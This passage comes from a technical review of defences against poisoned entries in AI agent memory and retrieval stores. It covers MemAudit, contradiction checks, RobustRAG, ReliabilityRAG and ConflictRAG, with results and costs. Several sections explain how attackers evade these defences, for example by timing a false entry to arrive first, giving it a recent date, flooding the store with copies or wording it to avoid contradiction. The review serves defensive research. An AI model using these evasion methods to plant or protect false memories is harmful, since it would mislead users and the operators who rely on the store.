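For split claims, the average Ω was 0.176, positive as in the example. For entries that depend on a situation, the removal effect was larger in that situation than in an ordinary one, by 0.242 on average. A removal test that uses only everyday questions would therefore underestimate the danger of these entries.

### MemAudit, an audit after harm has occurred

An operator who knows that an agent has done something harmful can use removal tests to look for the cause. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that starts from a log of harmful events, each consisting of a question *q\**, the harmful output *y\** and the entries the agent retrieved.

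1. For each retrieved entry *m*, MemAudit removes it from the store *M*, repeats the search and runs the agent again. The removal score is the reduction in harm:

$$\mathrm{CMIS}(m)=h(q^*,y^*)-h(q^*,y_{-m})$$

Here *y₋ₘ* is the new output, and *h* is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. MemAudit adds up the scores over all events.

2. It compares entries throughout the store with their neighbours, using an NLI model, which classifies pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. The structural score adds up the inconsistencies, weighted by similarity:

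$$\mathrm{CAS}(m)=\sum_{m'\in N(m)}w(m,m')\,\mathrm{sim}(m,m')$$

An entry that contradicts texts very similar to itself scores high.

3. It scales both scores to a common range and combines them, with 60 percent of the weight on removal and 40 percent on structure.
4. It ranks all the entries and deletes those at the top. Nothing leaves the store before the ranking is complete, so the order of the events does not affect the result.

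An entry with scaled scores of 1 for removal and 0 for structure gets 0.6 in total. One with 0.5 for removal and 1 for structure gets 0.7, so strong contradictions can make up for a smaller removal effect.

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit against MINJA, the attack through ordinary queries, on an agent that answers multiple-choice questions and one that shops on a simulated website. About 20 percent of the entries were poisoned in the first task and 15 percent in the second. The table shows attack success before and after the deletions.

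| Task and model | Before | Removal score only | Structural score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

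Deleting the same number of entries at random left attack success between 49 and 87 percent, so MemAudit's choice of entries mattered. The removal score alone probably falls short because, as in the account example, when an agent retrieves several poisoned entries, removing one can leave the others to sustain the attack.

The perfect results depend on the weights. With 40 or 80 percent of the weight on removal instead of 60, attack success after the audit was between 19 and 40 percent. The researchers report the setting that did best on the same tasks, and a new store might need a different one. Their figures for DeepSeek on the question task are also inconsistent, with 10 percent in the main results and zero in a later test with the same share of poison. They do not report how many good entries the audit deleted.

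MemAudit also stops working suddenly as the share of poisoned entries grows. On the question task, attack success after the audit jumped from zero to between 40 and 70 percent when the poisoned share rose from 20 to 25 percent. On the shopping task, it rose from zero at a 15 percent share to at least 80 percent at a 24 percent share. With that much poison, the false entries support one another, so they no longer contradict their neighbours and removing one has little effect. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the store in such cases.

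### Cost and timing

| Method | Main extra work | Labelled attacks needed | Access needed | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | One reading of each entry by a small model | No | Any model that gives word probabilities | Write time |
| GMTP | A gradient and up to ten gap-filling tests per retrieved entry | No | Encoder weights | Before the model answers |
| RevPRAG | About 0.002 seconds per answer, after training | Yes | Answering model's weights | Before the first word of the answer |
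| Levi's summary test | Ten reference summaries per subject and one per new combination | No | Word probabilities for TokenSAR | Before any user's question |
| CEG-RAG | A classifier on top of the reranker | Yes | Reranker weights | Before the model answers |
| D-SCAN | Attention statistics from one to ten answers | Yes | Answering model's weights | Before the user sees the answer |
| Removal test | One more answer for each entry or pair removed | No | Ability to rerun the question | Before the user sees the answer |
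| MemAudit | One rerun per retrieved entry and harmful event, plus NLI | No | Ability to rerun the agent | After harm |

GMTP took about 20 percent less time than the perplexity filter in the researchers' test because it runs only small models on a few retrieved entries. But it needs the question, so it can screen an entry when it is added to the store only if the operator supplies likely questions.

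The number of extra answers a removal test needs grows quickly with the number of retrieved entries. Testing each entry and each pair takes six extra answers with three entries and 55 with ten. MemAudit skips the pairs, but 30 harmful events with five retrieved entries each would still require 150 reruns. A shopping run can take up to 15 steps, so those reruns could require more than 2,000 calls to the model. An operator can accept this for an occasional investigation, but not for every question.

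Many chatbots display each word as the model writes it, but a system with D-SCAN or a removal test would have to hold back the whole answer until the check finished. An agent would also have to wait before acting, because a warning would come too late if, for example, a payment had already left the account.

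## Checking a new entry against what the store already says

MemAudit uses contradictions to trace harm that has already happened. An operator can also look for them when a new entry is written, before it has influenced any answer, by comparing its claims with those already in the store. This check does not depend on odd wording or an unusual embedding, so it can in principle catch a fluent planted text or a model's mistake. But it needs another entry on the same subject and a way to decide which of the two to believe.

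### From a new entry to a decision

1. A language model splits the entry into claims, which are short statements that each make one point and make sense on their own.
2. The system embeds each claim and fetches the nearest stored claims, for example the top ten.
3. An NLI model or a general language model judges whether the claims in each pair contradict each other.
4. The system accepts the new claim, replaces the old one, keeps both with dates, or quarantines the new one.

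Systems differ mainly in the last two steps. In *FadeMem* (2026), a language model labels each pair of memories as compatible, as contradictory, or as one containing the other. *Memanto* (2026) describes a system that shows the agent both memories and lets it replace the old one, keep the old one, or keep both and flag them for a human reviewer. In *MemGuard* (2026), the instructions tell the model to add a new claim rather than update an old one when in doubt, so that it does not overwrite valid history.

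The second step makes the check affordable. A store with a million entries contains

$$\binom{N}{2}=\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\approx 5\times 10^{11}$$

pairs. At a thousand judgements per second, comparing them all would take about 16 years. Comparing each entry with ten neighbours takes 10⁷ judgements, or less than three hours. A single new entry needs ten judgements instead of a million.

This shortcut misses any contradiction with an entry outside the ten neighbours, and any that appears only when three texts are read together. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) gives the example of a family that always spends its winter holiday in the tropics and also skis every winter. Both statements can be true, but not if a third text is right that the family takes only one holiday a year, always in winter. A million entries form about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ groups of three, which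 is too many to check.

Splitting text into claims can introduce errors too. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues had GPT-4o split 10,000 short passages into 89,300 claims. They selected 1,880 that other text seemed to contradict, and human annotators kept only the 955 that matched their source paragraphs. The error rate among all the claims was probably lower, because a distorted claim is more likely to look contradictory. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports a related problem in commercial memory products, which turn tentative remarks into confident facts. A check run only on the rewritten version may find a conflict that was not in the original.

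### Telling a contradiction from a change, a scope or an opinion

Suppose Ana wrote this entry in January 2026: "The Madrid canteen closes at 15:00. The food is excellent." A careful split yields two claims: "In January 2026, the Madrid canteen closed at 15:00" and "Ana finds the Madrid canteen's food excellent". The store then receives four new claims.

| New claim | Relation to the stored claims | Sensible action |
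|---|---|---|
| In January 2026, the Madrid canteen closed at 14:00. | Contradiction: same place and month, different time | Quarantine it and ask someone |
| Since May 2026, the Madrid canteen has closed at 14:00. | Change over time | Keep both, with dates |
| The Lisbon canteen closes at 14:00. | Difference of scope | Accept it |
| Ben finds the Madrid canteen's food poor. | Difference of opinion | Accept it, with Ben's name |

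If the split had dropped the dates, cities and names, the first three claims would all read "The canteen closes at 14:00", and the fourth would read "The food is poor". All four would seem to contradict Ana's entry, and three of the four flags would be false alarms.

Semnani and colleagues saw such errors in CLAIRE, their system for finding conflicts in Wikipedia. It compared facts from different periods, confused people or places with the same name, and treated two people's differing beliefs as a conflict. It also flagged harmless rounding and translated titles.

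Even a correct label doesn't show whether the new claim is true. The May claim looks like a change over time whether or not the canteen changed its hours, so an attacker can present a false claim as an update by giving it a recent date.

Sometimes an agent cannot resolve a conflict from the store alone and should ask the user. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested agents on such conflicts and found that they were weakest at asking for clarification.

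### How often models notice a contradiction

Gokul and colleagues tested whether language models can find contradictions among retrieved documents. They built 1,867 sets of documents from HotpotQA and used Claude 3 Sonnet to write the conflicting text. One document contradicted itself in 491 sets, two documents contradicted each other in 356, and 320 contained a conditional contradiction like the one about the family's holidays. The other 700 had no contradiction.

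Four models classified each set by whether it contained conflicting information. The prompt was either the question alone or the question with an instruction to think step by step. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

| Model | Prompt | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Direct | 29.6% | 5% | 90.1% |
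| Claude 3 Sonnet | Step by step | 56.6% | 5% | 95.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Direct | 3.6% | Under 1% | 91.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Step by step | 34.4% | 3% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Direct | 53.5% | 8% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Step by step | 19.8% | Under 1% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct | 1.0% | Under 1% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Step by step | 30.1% | 22% | 69.9% |

Thinking step by step helped three of the models but cut the larger Llama's detection rate by more than half. An operator therefore can't assume a prompt that works with one model will work with another.

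The precision looks high partly because 62 percent of the sets contained a contradiction. If one set in a hundred did, only about one in ten flags from Claude 3 Sonnet with step-by-step prompting would be correct.

Contradictions between two documents were the easiest to find. The larger Llama caught 89 percent of them with the direct prompt, and Claude 3 Sonnet caught 83 percent with step-by-step prompting. No model caught more than 46 percent of self-contradictions. The results for pairs are the most relevant to checking new entries, but some of the test pairs were crude. In one, the first document describes a program as a Macintosh application and the second denies it in nearly the same words. Models generally did worse when the conflict concerned a minor statement.

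The conditional contradictions are less reliable as a test. Human annotators who checked 40 of them found a conflict in only 17, so some of the models' apparent misses may be sets with no real contradiction.

These models date from 2024, but newer ones also struggle when no text states the conflict outright. *STALE* (2026) tests whether a model notices that new information has made an old memory invalid. For example, if a user mentions selling her car, a stored note about her parking space is outdated, though neither statement explicitly contradicts the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 55.2 percent overall accuracy, and most of the memory systems tested scored below 10 percent. Some models recognised that a memory was outdated but did not apply the new information.

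*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the wider task of deciding which claims to admit to a memory shared by six agents. The facts were fictional, so the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. Claude Opus 5 admitted 47 percent of the false claims and 44 percent of the true ones, so its decisions barely separated the two. Qwen3.5-9B admitted every claim.

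### Conflicts already present in Wikipedia

A contradiction check works best if the store is consistent to begin with. Semnani and colleagues built CLAIRE to find out how far this holds for Wikipedia. They call a claim *f* inconsistent with a collection *C* if any set of passages *E* in the collection refutes it:

$$\exists E\subseteq C:\ \mathrm{NLI}(E,f)=\text{Refutes}$$

A search for conflicts must continue even after it finds support. For instance, one Wikipedia table wrongly dates the creation of a French ducal title to 1492. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title in 1515, and a fact-checker who stopped after finding text that agreed with that date would miss the table.

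CLAIRE is an agent that alternates between searching and reasoning for up to ten steps, retrieving 15 passages per search. It can look up what distinguishes two things with similar names and ask a language model to explain specialist terms. It then scores the claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent, and shows a human reviewer the evidence.

The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly sampled claims from the English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those as real conflicts. The estimated share of conflicting claims is therefore 3.3 percent, with a 99 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 5.0 percent, or between 37.6 and 121.9 million claims across the whole encyclopedia. The true share may be higher, because CLAIRE can miss conflicts.

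GPT-4o split each short passage into an average of about nine claims. If conflicts were independent, about a quarter of such passages would contain at least one conflicting claim. An operator who ran a contradiction check on a store built from Wikipedia would therefore find many conflicts that no attacker had caused.

The researchers measured detection accuracy on 478 human-labelled claims, 41 percent of which were inconsistent. AUC is the ranking measure used in the earlier tests, on which guessing scores 0.5.

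| Method | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | 0.751 | 69.3% |
| One search, one judgement on all 20 passages | 0.730 | 69.0% |
| One search, a separate NLI judgement on each passage | 0.722 | 67.0% |

Labelling every claim consistent would have been right 59 percent of the time. CLAIRE's repeated searches added little to the simplest method. The test was harder than a random sample, though, because the researchers selected claims that already looked contradictory. More than half of the conflicts in the full set of labelled claims were numerical, and in 23 percent of all conflicts the two numbers, such as birth years, differed by only one. An entry in which an attacker changed one digit would look much like an ordinary mistake.

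CLAIRE was more clearly useful as an aid to people. In a small study, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7 percent more inconsistencies per hour with it than with their usual tools.

### How memory systems retire old facts

An agent's memory usually has to resolve conflicts without an editor. The original *Mem0* system could overwrite or delete any of the ten memories most similar to a new fact. In *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), Mem0 announced that the system would only add facts, because the earlier approach had sometimes erased information that was needed later.

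If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the new version of Mem0 keeps both locations. According to Mem0's *Platform* guide, the search then ranks relevant, current information higher. This does not work reliably yet. In the company's own test on a million tokens of conversation, contradiction resolution scored 35.7, the lowest of ten categories.

Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe a system that stores four times for each fact. Two record when the fact became true and stopped being true, and the other two record when the system added it and retired it. A language model compares each new fact with related ones. If two facts contradict each other and their periods overlap, the system ends the old one when the new one begins:

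$$t_{\text{invalid}}(\text{old})=t_{\text{valid}}(\text{new})$$

In the canteen example, the 15:00 closing time would be valid from January to May 2026, and the 14:00 time from May onwards. The system always gives priority to newer information. *TOKI* (2026) examined Graphiti, the software Zep runs on, and found that it retires facts by date and has no field for confidence. Zep links each fact to the messages it came from, but its *Context Graph overview* warns that this link does not guarantee the fact is correct.

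FadeMem weakens the older memory instead of ending it. If the old and new memories date from times τ_old and τ_new, the old one's strength *v* becomes

$$v\cdot\exp\!\left(-\rho\cdot\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{new}}-\tau_{\text{old}}}{W},\,0,\,1\right)\right)$$

The constant ρ sets how strong the effect is, and clip keeps the scaled age difference between 0 and 1. The reduction grows with the age difference, up to a difference of *W* days. This suits facts that go out of date, but a single false entry also does the most damage to the oldest facts.

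Keeping old facts makes mistakes reversible, but it can confuse the model answering questions. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), the model answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when the system stored the history as part of ordinary prose, and 72 when it stored each version as a separate dated fact, because the outdated values also reached the model. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) likewise found that an agent can answer incorrectly even after the system has resolved every conflict correctly.

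### When the newer statement is false

All these systems favour newer information in some way. This is reasonable when users move house or change jobs, but it fails when the newer entry is poisoned or hallucinated. For example, if a summariser wrongly records that a user who might move to Lisbon already lives there, the check may detect the conflict with her real address, but the update rule then retires the real address.

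| Rule | If the newer claim is true | If the newer claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite or delete the old claim | Correct answer | Wrong answer, and the true claim is gone |
| End the old claim but keep it | Correct answer | Wrong answer, but an operator can restore the true claim |
| Keep both and rank the newer higher | Usually a correct answer | Probably a wrong answer, though the model may see both claims |
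| Quarantine the newer claim | Outdated answer until someone approves the change | Correct answer |

*MoM* (2026) makes the case against the first rule, since a system that overwrites cannot recover from a wrong decision using its memory alone.

A system can also store how probable each value is. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes a memory that updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. With two possible values, a statement in favour of a value with probability *p* changes it to

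$$p'=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)}$$

where ε is the assumed chance that the statement is wrong. Suppose the memory gives a 95 percent probability to the correct payment account and 5 percent to the attacker's. With ε = 0.01, a single false statement raises the attacker's account to 84 percent. The memory gives way almost as easily as one that simply keeps the latest statement, because it treats every statement as 99 percent reliable.

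With ε = 0.4, one false statement raises the probability to only 7 percent, but ten raise it to 75 percent. With ε = 0.5, repetition has no effect. The defence therefore depends on assigning low reliability to the right statements.

Singh found that reliability scores based only on wording were easy to exploit, because a confidently phrased false statement scored 0.96. The proposed defence also scores the source and uses the lower of the two scores. When an attacker flooded the memory with false statements, the attack never succeeded against this defence but always succeeded against simpler methods. However, a true correction from an untrusted source would also have little effect. The system must also remember that a claim came from an untrusted source after a trusted agent repeats it, and Singh did not build that part.

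### False entries that arrive first

A genuine contradiction proves that at least one of two claims is false, but not which one. A rule that favours the older claim keeps the true one only if it arrived first, and a rule that favours the newer claim keeps it only if it arrived second. An attacker who knows the rule can therefore time a false entry so that the store keeps it.

Quarantine has the same weakness. If a false entry is already in the store, the check flags the true one that arrives later, and a reviewer sees the warning on the wrong entry. Several planted copies make this worse because they could fill all ten nearest-neighbour places. The true claim would then appear to contradict everything on the subject, while older entries that support it would never reach the judge.

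A false claim about something not yet in the store contradicts no existing entry, so it passes the check. Li and colleagues found that once an uncontested false belief was in shared memory, each of the four language models they used repeated it in 97 to 99 percent of tests when answering from that memory.

They also tested a consistency check from A-MemGuard, a published defence, on each new claim together with its cited sources and the nearest stored beliefs. The check admitted 82 to 100 percent of the false claims because their cited sources supported them. Using Mem0 as the store did not help much either. It merged many repeated claims, but mostly by merging new false claims into false beliefs already in the store.

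Only one rule kept false answers low while still letting the model answer many questions. It admitted a claim if a current source labelled as authoritative supported it and nothing contradicted it, without judging whether the text was true. Under this rule, the model gave the false answer in 6 to 9 percent of tests, compared with 22 to 47 percent under the other rules that still let it answer questions. But the model gave no correct answers under this rule in one group of scenarios, and the rule could not reliably stop a reworded false claim that carried an authoritative label.

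New subjects are common in an agent's memory. When a company starts working with a new supplier, the first entry with the supplier's bank details has nothing to contradict, and the system will judge later entries against that first one. To check it, the company would need evidence from outside the store, such as the signed contract.

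## Comparing retrieved entries with one another before answering

A false entry passes a write-time contradiction check if it is the first on its subject, but the store may also hold true entries on that subject by the time somebody asks a question. The search then returns them together, and the system can check whether they agree. In one family of methods, the language model answers the question from each retrieved entry separately, and the system leaves out entries whose answers disagree with the rest. This comparison can catch even a single planted text, whereas clustering the retrieved entries can reveal only planted texts that resemble one another.

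### Separate answers and a vote

In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the retrieved entries together, so one planted entry can override the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design called isolate-then-aggregate to prevent this. The system, RobustRAG, divides the retrieved entries into groups of one or more. The model answers from each group separately, so a planted entry can corrupt only its own group's answer. RobustRAG then combines the answers.

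A simple vote does not work on free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, discards those that appear in too few answers, and has the model answer again using only the remaining keywords. It counts each keyword once per answer, so a passage that repeats "Fuji" fifty times adds only one to the count. Another version adds up, across the separate groups, the probabilities that the model gives each possible next word.

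This design allows a guarantee, which is easiest to see with a multiple-choice question and a plain vote. Suppose the search returns ten passages, of which at most two are planted, so at least eight good ones remain. Five of the eight lead to the answer Everest, two lead to K2, and one gives no answer. The two planted passages can raise K2 to four votes at most, so Everest wins whatever they contain. In general, the answer is safe from *k′* planted passages if

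$$n_1-n_2>k'$$

where *n₁* and *n₂* are the votes that the leading answer and the runner-up get from the remaining good passages. For the keyword version, the researchers check every set of keywords that an attacker could cause to remain.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole system, but it assumes a limit on how many retrieved passages are planted. The useful genuine passages must also outnumber the planted ones. Xiang and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since otherwise even a person could not work out the truth from the passages alone. They mostly test small attacks, such as one planted passage among ten.

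On RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, RobustRAG answered 71 percent correctly without an attack, and its guarantee covered 38 percent of the questions. Plain retrieval answered 69 percent correctly, with no guarantee. Calculating the guarantee requires clean passages and known correct answers, so an operator can use it to measure the defence on a test set but not to check whether a particular live answer is safe.

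### The largest set without contradictions

A few keywords may be enough for a short answer, but they leave out much of what a longer answer needs. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which documents the model should read in full.

1. The model answers the question from each retrieved document alone. If it replies "I don't know", the system drops that document.
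2. An NLI model tests every pair of answers. If it gives a contradiction a probability of at least 0.5, the system treats the two documents as contradictory.
3. The system builds a graph with an edge between every two contradictory documents. It then finds the largest set of documents with no edges between them, known as a maximum independent set.
4. If several sets are equally large, the system compares their best-ranked documents, then their second-best, and so on, and keeps the set that first has a better rank.
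5. The model answers the question from the documents in that set.

Ten documents form 45 pairs and 1,024 subsets. Twenty form about a million subsets, which an ordinary processor can still check in milliseconds.

Suppose an agent looks up the account for supplier payments. The true account ends in 2090, but an attacker has planted documents that list one ending in 4417.

| Case | Ranks of documents with 2090 | Ranks of documents with 4417 | Documents kept | Answer |
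|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two against two, true document first | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 1, 4 | 2090 |
| Two against two, planted document first | 2, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 4417 |
| Three of five planted | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 4417 |

In the first two cases, each side forms a set of two, and the side with the top-ranked document wins. The ranks of the other documents do not matter, so documents 1, 9 and 10 would also beat documents 2, 3 and 4.

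In the third case, the system removes the two true documents before the model writes its answer, even though they rank highest, because it uses rank only to break ties. With plain retrieval, the model would have received both account numbers and might have detected the conflict.

### Conditions for the guarantee

If the NLI model makes no mistakes and fewer than half of the documents are planted, the largest set without edges is guaranteed to consist of exactly the good documents. The good documents all agree, so there are no edges between them. Every planted document contradicts every good one, so no set without edges can contain both kinds.

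Shen and colleagues also prove a weaker result for an imperfect NLI model. Let *m* be the number of good documents, ε₁ the probability that the NLI model wrongly finds a contradiction between two good documents, and ε₂ the probability that it misses one between a good document and a planted one. The theorem requires that at most a fifth of the documents are planted and that

$$\varepsilon_1<\frac{\mu}{m},\qquad \varepsilon_2<\frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

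for some constants μ between 0 and ½ and δ between 0 and 1. Here *e* is the constant 2.718. The probability that the system keeps a planted document then falls exponentially as the number of retrieved documents grows.

With 20 documents, 16 of them good, and μ = ¼, ε₁ must be below 1.6 percent and ε₂ below about 25 percent. With 100 documents, 80 of them good, ε₁ must be below 0.3 percent. Under the theorem, more documents therefore give more safety only if the NLI model also has a lower false-alarm rate, and retrieving more text does not make the model more accurate. The proof also assumes that the model's errors are independent, but the model might misjudge an oddly worded document every time it compares it with another.

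Simulations that relax the theorem's conditions are more encouraging. The researchers generated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with ε₁ at 5 percent and ε₂ at 20 or 40 percent, neither of which meets the conditions for ten or 20 documents. The chance of keeping a planted document stayed near zero until about three of ten documents, or seven of 20, were planted.

The theorem also assumes that a planted document makes the same claim when the model reads it alone as when it reads it with others. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write one that behaves differently in the two situations, and their proof does not cover that case.

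### Results with planted documents

The researchers retrieved passages with Google Search and replaced one of the top ten with text that supported a false answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 RealtimeQA questions.

| Model and method | No attack | False text at rank 1 | False text at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, plain retrieval | 64 | 43 | 17 |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG with keywords | 56 | 53 | 55 |
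| Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| GPT-4o mini, plain retrieval | 77 | 45 | 55 |
| GPT-4o mini, RobustRAG with keywords | 71 | 67 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini, ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |

ReliabilityRAG helped less on 500 questions from Natural Questions. With GPT-4o mini and a false text at rank 1, accuracy fell from 66.6 to 58.6 percent with plain retrieval and from 66.0 to 64.2 percent with ReliabilityRAG. ReliabilityRAG had a larger advantage over RobustRAG on long answers. When Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters wrote short biographies without an attack, a language model graded them 73 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 56 with RobustRAG.

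Contradiction judgements probably did not account for all of the improvement. In another test on RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, the researchers reversed each NLI verdict with a probability of one half, which made the verdicts random. With a planted instruction at rank 10, accuracy was 12 percent with plain retrieval, 51 percent with random verdicts and 60 percent with the normal version of ReliabilityRAG. Most of the gain must therefore have come from other steps, such as dropping documents that don't answer the question and preferring high-ranked ones. The NLI model contributed more when the instruction was at rank 1, where accuracy was 49 percent with plain retrieval, 55 percent with random verdicts and 68 percent with normal ones.

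The tests with several planted documents used better search results than a real search would return, because the researchers first replaced every passage that lacked the correct answer with a rephrased passage that contained it. When four of the ten documents carried planted instructions, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52 percent of RealtimeQA questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26 percent.

In the original search results, only 26 percent of the passages for RealtimeQA contained the correct answer word for word, compared with 31 and 19 percent for the other two question sets. If only two or three of ten passages support the true answer, three planted ones can match or outnumber them. An operator should therefore compare the number of planted documents with the number that answer the question correctly, not with all ten.

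### Sampling from longer lists of results

With 50 documents, there are too many possible sets to check, so Shen and colleagues draw two documents at random, have the model answer from that pair, and repeat this 20 times. They then apply the same graph method to the 20 answers. Each document's weight in the draw is 0.9 times that of the one ranked just above it, so rank 1 has about 10 percent of the total weight and rank 50 about 0.06 percent.

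If planted documents have a total weight of 10 percent, a pair is clean with a probability of 0.9², or 0.81. The probability that fewer than half of the 20 pairs are clean is then at most

$$\exp\!\big(-2\times 20\times(0.81-0.5)^2\big)\approx 0.021$$

One planted document at rank 1 has about this weight. In the experiment with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, however, a planted instruction at rank 1 succeeded for about 22 percent of the questions. The calculation counts every clean pair as a vote for the truth, but many clean documents do not answer the question. The system drops those, which gives the planted document a larger share of the remaining votes. At rank 50, where the system rarely draws the planted document, the attack succeeded for about 1 percent of the questions.

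Shen and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker whose false answers were worded to avoid strictly contradicting the true one. With the planted document at rank 1, the system kept it for 72.4 percent of questions, up from 61.4 percent. Accuracy did not fall, because the vaguer answers misled the model less. They say their method still needs testing against a wider range of adaptive attacks.

### Comparing the plans that memories lead to

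Many entries in an agent's memory describe how to do something, so there may be no short answer to compare. A-MemGuard, whose consistency check let through most false claims in the tests by Li and colleagues, compares the reasoning that different memories lead to. Suppose an agent handling a refund retrieves five records of earlier refunds. Four would lead it to check the order number and return the money to the card used for the purchase, while the fifth would lead it to skip the check and pay into a new account. The fifth plan stands out even if the record reads like an ordinary note.

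This comparison also works only if most of the retrieved records are sound. If three of the five came from MINJA, the attack carried out through ordinary queries, the sound plans would look unusual.

### A cheap classifier before the language model

A language model can judge contradictions between documents directly, but five documents already form ten pairs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, reduce the cost by giving each pair to a small classifier first. The classifier receives the embeddings *eᵢ* and *eⱼ* of the two documents, each computed together with the question, as well as their difference and product in every position:

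$$f_{ij}=[\,e_i;\;e_j;\;|e_i-e_j|;\;e_i\odot e_j\,]$$

If the classifier's confidence for a pair is at least 0.7, the system uses its classification. Otherwise, it sends the pair to a language model. The classifier alone handled 73 percent of the pairs.

| Detector | Accuracy | Cost for 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language model for every pair | 95.1% | $34.00 |
| Classifier alone | 89.2% | $0 in model fees |
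| Classifier, then language model | 90.8% | $12.80 |

Combining the classifier with the language model costs 62 percent less than using the language model for every pair, but it is only 1.6 points more accurate than the classifier alone. Some of the classifier's high-confidence labels must be wrong, and those pairs are never passed to the language model.

ConflictRAG detected 85.6 percent of the contradictory pairs, and 92.1 percent of its flags were correct. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 5 percent. If the errors were independent, about four in ten questions whose ten pairs contain no conflicts would get at least one false flag.

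ConflictRAG, by Wang and colleagues, handles conflicts between sources according to their type. For a change over time, it gives priority to the latest source, and for a difference of opinion, it presents all the views. For a factual conflict, a language model scores each source on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. Criteria on which the sources differ more get more weight. On 200 factual conflicts, this scoring method chose the source that human annotators considered correct in 82.7 percent of cases, compared with 78.3 percent when a language model chose directly.

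Choosing sources this way seems to work better than relying on agreement alone when the conflicting text was not planted deliberately. On ConflictQA, where retrieved evidence contradicts what a model learned in training, ConflictRAG answered 68.9 percent of questions correctly, compared with 57.8 percent for a simpler method that keeps only a consistent subset of documents. Wang and colleagues did not test a poisoning attack, though. Authority and recency had the most influence on the choice, and a planted text could claim to come from an official source and carry a recent date.

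### Running cost

ReliabilityRAG needs one model answer per document and another at the end, so 10 documents require 11 answers instead of one. The added time depends heavily on the software and hardware.

*CleanBase* reports that ReliabilityRAG took 162.9 seconds per question on an RTX 4090 graphics card, compared with 8.4 seconds for plain retrieval. Because ReliabilityRAG was so slow, the paper tests it on only one store and one attack. TrustRAG, which clusters the retrieved entries before a language model checks them, took 19.9 seconds.

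Shen and colleagues measured a median of 0.61 seconds for ReliabilityRAG and 0.17 seconds for plain retrieval, using Mistral-7B and ten documents on an A100, a more powerful data-centre card. Answering from the separate documents took 0.27 seconds, the NLI tests 0.03 seconds, and the search for the largest set less than 0.001 seconds. With 50 documents and sampling, the total was 1.32 seconds.

Hardware alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the slowdown was about nineteenfold in one test and less than fourfold in the other. Shen and colleagues processed the separate answers in batches, so generating them one at a time would be much slower. Batching reduces waiting time, but an operator whose model provider charges by the amount of text would still pay for all 11 answers.

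### When the true entries are in the minority

Agreement is strong evidence only if the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose three sources are each right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with a probability of

$$0.8^3+3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2=0.896$$

If three retrieved entries are each right 80 percent of the time but two of them copied the third, they always agree, and their shared answer is still right only 80 percent of the time. Texts planted by one attacker are an extreme case, because repeating a false claim adds no evidence for it. Counting one vote per original source would help, but RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG count passages or documents, and many stores do not record where an entry came from.

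Most of the retrieved pages can also be wrong even when none has been poisoned. Wang and colleagues give the example of vitamin D guidelines, which recommended 400 units in 2010 and 600 to 800 in 2020. If a search returned three pages with the old figure and one with the new, ReliabilityRAG would keep the three old pages and remove the current one.

If only one retrieved entry answers the question, there is nothing to compare it with. ReliabilityRAG drops the entries that lead to "I don't know", and the remaining one forms the largest set by itself. Having only one relevant entry is likely to be common in an agent's memory, which may hold just one note about a user's address or a supplier's account.

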